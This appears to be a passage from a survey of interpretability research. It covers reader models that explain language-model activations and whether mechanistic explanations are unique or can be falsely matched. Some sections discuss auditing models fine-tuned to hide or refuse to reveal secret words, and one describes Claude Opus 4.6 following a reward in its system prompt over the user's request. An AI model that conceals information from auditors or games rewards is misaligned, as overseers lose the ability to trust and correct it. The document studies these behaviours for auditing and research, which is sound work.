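An explanation as large as the network itself is little help to a person who wants to know why a model did something. Several groups have instead trained a second language model (the reader) to describe the activations of the first (the subject) in plain English. Nobody has to trace a circuit by hand, but the reader is also a large network that nobody has traced, so researchers have to check its answers in cases where they already know the correct answer.

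A reader model can recover the content of the subject model's prompt, but anyone with the prompt already has that information. It can also name an intermediate step that the text never mentions, such as Texas in the question about Dallas, or predict what the subject will do, which is what a forecaster needs. Success at one of these tasks is not evidence that the reader can do the others.

### Three designs

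Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the subject to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's forward pass, software adds one of the subject's activation vectors, $v_i$, to the oracle's residual stream $h_i$ at each placeholder:

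$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The rescaling makes vectors from different layers comparable in size. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the subject's hidden instructions, such as which tone the instructions required. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

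This training requires someone to know what the activations should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the problem by pairing two copies of the subject. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a single activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs of text, $z$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared error of the rebuilt vector $R(z)$, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

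$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation, $\bar{h}$, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic researchers trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would be keeping track of at the end of a text. The NLA's explanations keep the style of those summaries.

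Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a reader to predict what comes next. An encoder compresses each activation vector $a$ into a short list of concepts:

$$a' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b).$$

TopK keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the subject, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder is not given the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

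In training, the subject model processes 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compresses its activations at the last 16, and the decoder uses the result to predict the next 16 tokens. The target is the real continuation of the text; training the decoder to match the subject model's own predictions gave slightly worse results. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about its user.

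The list of concepts lets a person check what an answer was based on. For example, when the subject refused a harmful request, it gave the user's safety as the reason. The decoder instead gave legal liability as the reason, and concepts related to liability were active.

### Facts that are not in the prompt

A reader could do well on many tests by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that. Li and colleagues (a different Li from the bracket experiments) raised this objection in 2025 and proposed a test called PersonaQA. Researchers fine-tune the subject on biographies of invented people, then give it a prompt containing only a name. The reader has to report facts about that person, such as a favourite food. Earlier readers did barely better than chance.

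Karvonen and colleagues responded by running their own version with 100 invented people. They had trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracles' training data, so the oracles must have read something from the activations. But they missed most of the facts the fine-tuned models had learned, since the open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

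The researchers also tested oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. It beat all such methods across three tests with hidden information, but in one of them it did worse than having the subject model complete a phrase such as "The secret is".

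NLAs can also recover secret words from fine-tuned models they were not trained on. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran an original model and a fine-tuned version on the same neutral prompt and gave the verbalizer the difference between their activations. Across four models, the verbalizer named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned versions, although it had trained only on single activations from the originals. The result for the word "book" is doubtful because the verbalizer often produced that word for every version.

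This transfer has limits. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version with far more additional training. In a test of identifying what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give, the average grade out of 5 was 2.67 for NLAs, 3.18 for oracles, and 3.55 for a method that needs no trained reader.

Even so, these readers' clearest success on data unlike their training data is recovering secret words and invented biographies. The secret word may be an intermediate step when the model is composing a hint, because it has to use the word to do so, but on a neutral prompt the word is only a trace of the fine-tuning.

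### An oracle that stops reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the fine-tuned model it will examine can make the oracle worse. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hint at one of five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the secret word exactly | Named the word or something close in meaning |
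|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A version with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A version with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

When the subjects had learned to refuse questions about the word instead of giving hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The oracles that failed to give the secret word still contained information about it. A probe could identify the word from an oracle's own late activations, and undoing the fine-tuning in the oracle's middle layers made the oracle more likely to give the word. In a subject model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" version gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on the "moon" version did the reverse.

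One plausible reason is that the secret word was in the background throughout training and none of the training questions asked for it, so training didn't penalize the oracle for ignoring it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues got the opposite result when they rewarded NLAs for naming secret words. On versions of Qwen2.5-7B with new secret words, the share of explanations that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words, but their result should worry auditors because the oracles that missed the word often confidently gave a wrong one.

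### Naming an intermediate step

NLAs do well at naming intermediate steps that a model doesn't state. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports that, given eight tries, an NLA named the intermediate step in 81.5% of multi-step questions, or 70.7% under a different scoring rule. The NLA's explanations are long, which gives the right word more chances to appear.

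Naming a step correctly also doesn't prove that the reader found it in the activation. If the reader recovers "Dallas" and "capital of the state", it can work out "Texas". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could in principle make such inferences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a benchmark by Blank and colleagues whose questions involve a middle step, such as "iron" in a question about the symbol for element 26. A language model that read only the prompt also did well on it.

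Editing an explanation gives better evidence, because it tests whether the model uses the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". They changed the rabbit rhyme in the explanation to a mouse rhyme and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations at the line break. This changed the rhyme about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

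Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to say "mouse". In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention any number, so it probably changed something that comes before the choice of answer. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

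### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the subject is reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation included a reference to a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were right more often than statements about specific details, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as training continued. The researchers advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. But they could check only statements about the text, so it isn't clear that this advice works for statements about what the subject plans or believes.

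In October 2026, Denamganaï explained why a high reconstruction score can't rule out such errors. Suppose a verbalizer $V$ began to write "copyright" wherever it now writes "trademark", and the reverse, and the reconstructor $R$ learned to swap the words back. If $\sigma$ is the swap, then

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V) = R\circ V.$$

The rebuilt activations would be exactly the same, and so would the score, but the text would mislead a person reading it. An explanation also never has to rule out a similar but false description to score well.

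The proof establishes a limit of the score, but it doesn't show that real NLAs use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested for such a code by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. Denamganaï also concluded that private codes do not explain the errors. The initial training matters more. According to Denamganaï's paper, Zhang and Turner trained one NLA from plausible descriptions and another from implausible ones. They scored 0.70 and 0.68 respectively, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's statements plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

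To measure how useful the explanations are, Denamganaï wrote a short true description of some aspect of a conversation and up to eight false ones that changed one or two details. A language model then had to pick the true one using only the NLA's explanation. If $A$ is the share of false descriptions that the true one outranks, and $A_0$ is the same share with an explanation taken from a different conversation, the gain is

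$$\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain was about 25%. An oracle's description of Gemma's activations gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. The explanations worked much better for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from. They therefore convey the topic of the prompt but lose most of the details needed to tell a true description from a similar false one.

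This test favours the transcript, since the true descriptions were written from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their own accuracy tests. They value NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought to test. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies, and later found such data.

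### Predicting what the subject will do

The Russian example is close to a prediction, since the explanations mentioned the language of the reply before the subject model wrote it. But the researchers chose the five transcripts because the language had switched, and they did not report how often the explanations mention a foreign language when the subject model then answers in English.

Huang and colleagues tested their decoder on new kinds of question about the subject's behaviour. They trained it on 78 facts that the subject might assume about a user, such as marital status, and tested it on age and gender. The labels came partly from behaviour, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the subject's answers to several questions fitted one assumption. With enough training, the decoder did about as well as a reader that received the full activations. In some conversations,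 however, the system message stated the user's gender. Although the decoder received activations only from the user's message, a person with the full prompt could have read the answer.

The most demanding test is to determine whether a hint changed a model's answer, which the transcript does not settle. Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (X)". Some hints changed the model's answer, and others pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. Running the model again without the hint distinguished the two cases. To tell them apart from a single run, a reader has to know how the model would have answered without the hint.

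On one set of questions, a simple probe distinguished the two cases with an AUC-ROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, so the activations contained relevant information. But none of the 465 NLA explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Judges that used the explanations gained at most 8%, and an oracle's descriptions of Gemma's activations were no more useful.

This test of oracles was limited because Denamganaï asked the oracle only to "Describe this text" and used a layer the oracle had not been trained on. A direct question about the hint might have worked better. Still, no reader in these studies predicted a subject's later output on unfamiliar inputs better than someone could by reading the transcript.

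## Why an explanation can fit one set of inputs and fail on another

A system trained to describe a model's activations can produce a fluent but false description. Explanations that researchers trace by hand can also mislead, even if they pass every test on the inputs used to develop them. Some are correct but leave out another mechanism, such as the late preference for safe moves that overrides look-ahead in Leela. Others are wrong, or are one of many that fit, and the usual tests don't show it.

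### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12 and learned to represent them as points on circles.

The Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in similar networks, uses such a circle by adding the angles of the two numbers, like moving a clock hand forward. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. On a clock face, for example, 8 + 6 and 12 + 2 both give 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1, directly opposite.

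On a 12-hour clock, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\bigl(30^\circ(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \bigl|\cos\bigl(15^\circ(a-b)\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(30^\circ(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock: right answer | Clock: next best | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next best |
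|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1 + 6 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. The Pizza algorithm therefore cannot distinguish between 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, even though they have different answers.

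Zhong and colleagues found the Clock algorithm in a network with ordinary attention and the Pizza algorithm in one with constant attention weights. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so a researcher who looked no further would probably have concluded that both used the Clock. But the Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two numbers, so a small change to either number's representation should affect the scores in the same way. The two effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The reduced network also failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart, as the Pizza formula predicts.

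The complete network avoids most of these errors by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The complete network's answers are therefore much like those of a network that uses the Clock, and the two explanations differ mainly in what they predict for a damaged or simplified network. A circular arrangement of numbers doesn't determine how a model adds them, so the same caution applies to the helix that researchers have proposed for addition in language models.

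### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In this case, better measurements identified the algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests can ever rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

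They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each and 45,543 in total. In each interpretation, every neuron acts as some logical operation. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

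The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had fewer parts to spare for each. Language models may benefit in the same way, since they use the same weights for many tasks. But size alone doesn't seem to help. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

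They also suggest a pragmatic view: researchers may not need a unique explanation if each one supports correct predictions. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, the differences between explanations of the XOR network don't matter to someone who only wants to predict its answers, because it has just four possible inputs, apart from some noise, and every explanation gives the right answer for all of them.

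This reply works only as long as the explanations make the same predictions. The counting and nesting rules for brackets, for example, gave the same answers on the training strings but not on the new ones. Méloux and colleagues point out that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because an explanation with one more neuron than its rival is not obviously wrong.

### When the mapping does the computation

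The interchange test, which copies a variable from one run into another, needs a mapping that translates between the activations and the algorithm's variables. In distributed alignment search, the method used to locate the price checks, this mapping must be a rotation, which is a kind of linear map. The general theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted mapping can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. A flexible enough mapping can then act as a lookup table: it can identify the two inputs used in an exchange from their activations,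 find the answer the algorithm would give after the exchange, and supply activations that make the network give that answer. Because the mapping does the computation, the match is not evidence of how the network normally works.

A proposed algorithm can pass the interchange test even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues (2025) tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear mapping, untrained models with random weights scored 100% on the interchange test. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping gave nearly perfect scores throughout training.

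Sutter and colleagues (2025) tested a learned mapping on names that were not in its training examples, and it scored low. A mapping that has only memorized how to produce the right answers is likely to fail on new inputs. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on inputs outside that data.

Defenders of causal abstraction reply that it was never meant to allow every mapping. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of mappings. They compare the problem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system could count as running almost any computation.

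Later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. In one network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, researchers found no match using sets of individual neurons, but they found one using a rotation. Geiger and colleagues say that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although there were examples in small recurrent networks. These are reasonable grounds for starting with linear mappings. But researchers who look mainly for linear structure are unlikely to find nonlinear structure, so the lack of examples in large language models is weak evidence that none exist there.

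### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the mapping doesn't eliminate false matches either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. Swapping activations between two prompts can then make the first direction control the second, even though the model itself never connects them.

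For example, English verbs have the same form whether the subject is male or female. Suppose the activations are two numbers. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The second determines the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". The second number is −1 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so the model correctly continues both with "is".

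| Run | Gender number | Verb number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | is |
| First run, with the diagonal component copied from the second | 0 | 2 | are |
| Second run, with the diagonal component copied from the first | 0 | −4 | is |

The exchange copies only the component along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase equally. It adds 3 to each number in the first run and subtracts 3 from each number in the second. The results fit the rule that women take plural verbs, although the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

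Rotations produced a partial match to this rule in Pythia-1B, a real language model. A slightly more flexible linear map controlled the verb much more strongly. Sutter and colleagues (2026) also prove that rotations alone can produce such false matches, under stricter conditions.

The same thing can happen with an explanation more plausible than the gender rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues (2026) looked for this step in Llama-3.1-8B. Using their map, they could copy "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 and change the model's answer from 91 to 81, as expected if the model carries the 1. But when they removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%.

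The model might have had a backup, so this doesn't prove that the subspace normally plays no part. The researchers could also use the information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is stronger evidence because no ordinary method of addition would do that. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, prompts with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions of the subspace that produce singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, all the prompts began in a region where the output did not change.

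Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered an earlier version of the criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that its definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated the method. This reply only partly applies to Sutter and colleagues (2026), because they chose pairs of properties, such as gender and verb number, that a competent model has no reason to connect. A false match might also explain why some subspaces that controlled a model's verdicts on computer programs predicted correctness no better than random subspaces, but nobody has tested this.

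Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers should state their identification assumptions, meaning what has to be true for an experiment to support its causal claim. In the carry experiment, one assumption is that the exchange uses a pathway the model normally uses. An author would have to say whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Economists already follow a similar norm when they claim that a policy caused an effect.

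The features that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations may not be the model's own basic units, though researchers often treat them that way. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Which features researchers find therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size they choose.

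Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section on identification assumptions in ten papers and found none. A second check of 30 papers also found none, but it relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so these counts don't show how common the omission is, but the argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on the counts.

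### Simplified models that stop matching

An explanation can also fail because it leaves out details that make little difference on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict the type of the next closing bracket in correctly nested strings, which had 20 types of bracket and were up to ten levels deep. The models were nearly perfect on strings with unfamiliar arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

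The second layer finds the right bracket by attending to the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step, as researchers often do to make a model easier to interpret. They took the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. A version with eight directions also failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original still succeeded.

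As a smaller example, suppose the simplified model retains only whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. After "([]", the unmatched bracket is "(", at depth 1, so the model looks for the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth. It skips "[", which is at depth 2, and correctly chooses "(". Odd or even is enough when brackets are nested at most two levels deep. After "([{}]", the unmatched bracket is again "(", but "{" is more recent and is at depth 3, which is also odd. The simplified model therefore predicts "}" instead of ")". Friedman and colleagues found that the strongest directions in their models separated odd from even depths, and that many of the original model's errors came from attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low.

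A simplified model can also outperform the original. In another version, the second layer attended only to its highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A forecaster who used it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

The researchers repeated the first kind of simplification on four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the originals less well on the new languages, but no worse on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and keywords and larger for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one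 head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs would help in some cases. It would not help if an important feature varied too little to be among the strongest directions. Their experiments used small models and simplified only one part at a time, so they don't show how large the gap would be for a complete circuit in a large language model. Attribution graphs also rely on a simplified model. Ablations on familiar inputs can mislead too, as they did with the bracket models.

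### Tests that could prove an explanation wrong

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish how well an explanation fits the data available when someone proposed it from how well it predicts data that person did not have. Researchers can keep the two separate by writing down the prediction, and what would count as failure, before they run the model. Otherwise they can rescue almost any explanation by adding an exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore prefer explanations that are hard to vary, which means that no small edit would increase

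$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $k(E)$ measures its complexity. An exception that adds 20 bits of complexity is worth making only if it improves the fit by more than 20 bits.

The new inputs should be ones on which rival explanations disagree, and a large random sample of ordinary inputs may contain very few of these. For example, the sum 256 + 142 helped show whether a model had a limited look-ahead or simply had trouble with carrying. The best input for telling the Clock from the Pizza is a pair of opposite numbers in a network reduced to one circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between new data that anyone might have collected and observations that researchers seek out because the results could refute the explanation.

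Claims about a mechanism need a simple baseline as much as forecasts do. Researchers can get one by applying the same method to an untrained network or a random subspace.

Researchers should also report how much of the computation their explanation leaves out, and compare that figure with the one for a rival explanation. The Clock formula explained 75% of the variation in a network that used the Pizza algorithm, which might have seemed like a success without the Pizza formula for comparison. Compact proofs account for such omissions automatically. Where a proof isn't practical, researchers can run the simplified model beside the original and report how often they agree, with separate figures for familiar and new inputs. If the bracket model reduced to four directions had been tested only on familiar strings, it would have agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time.
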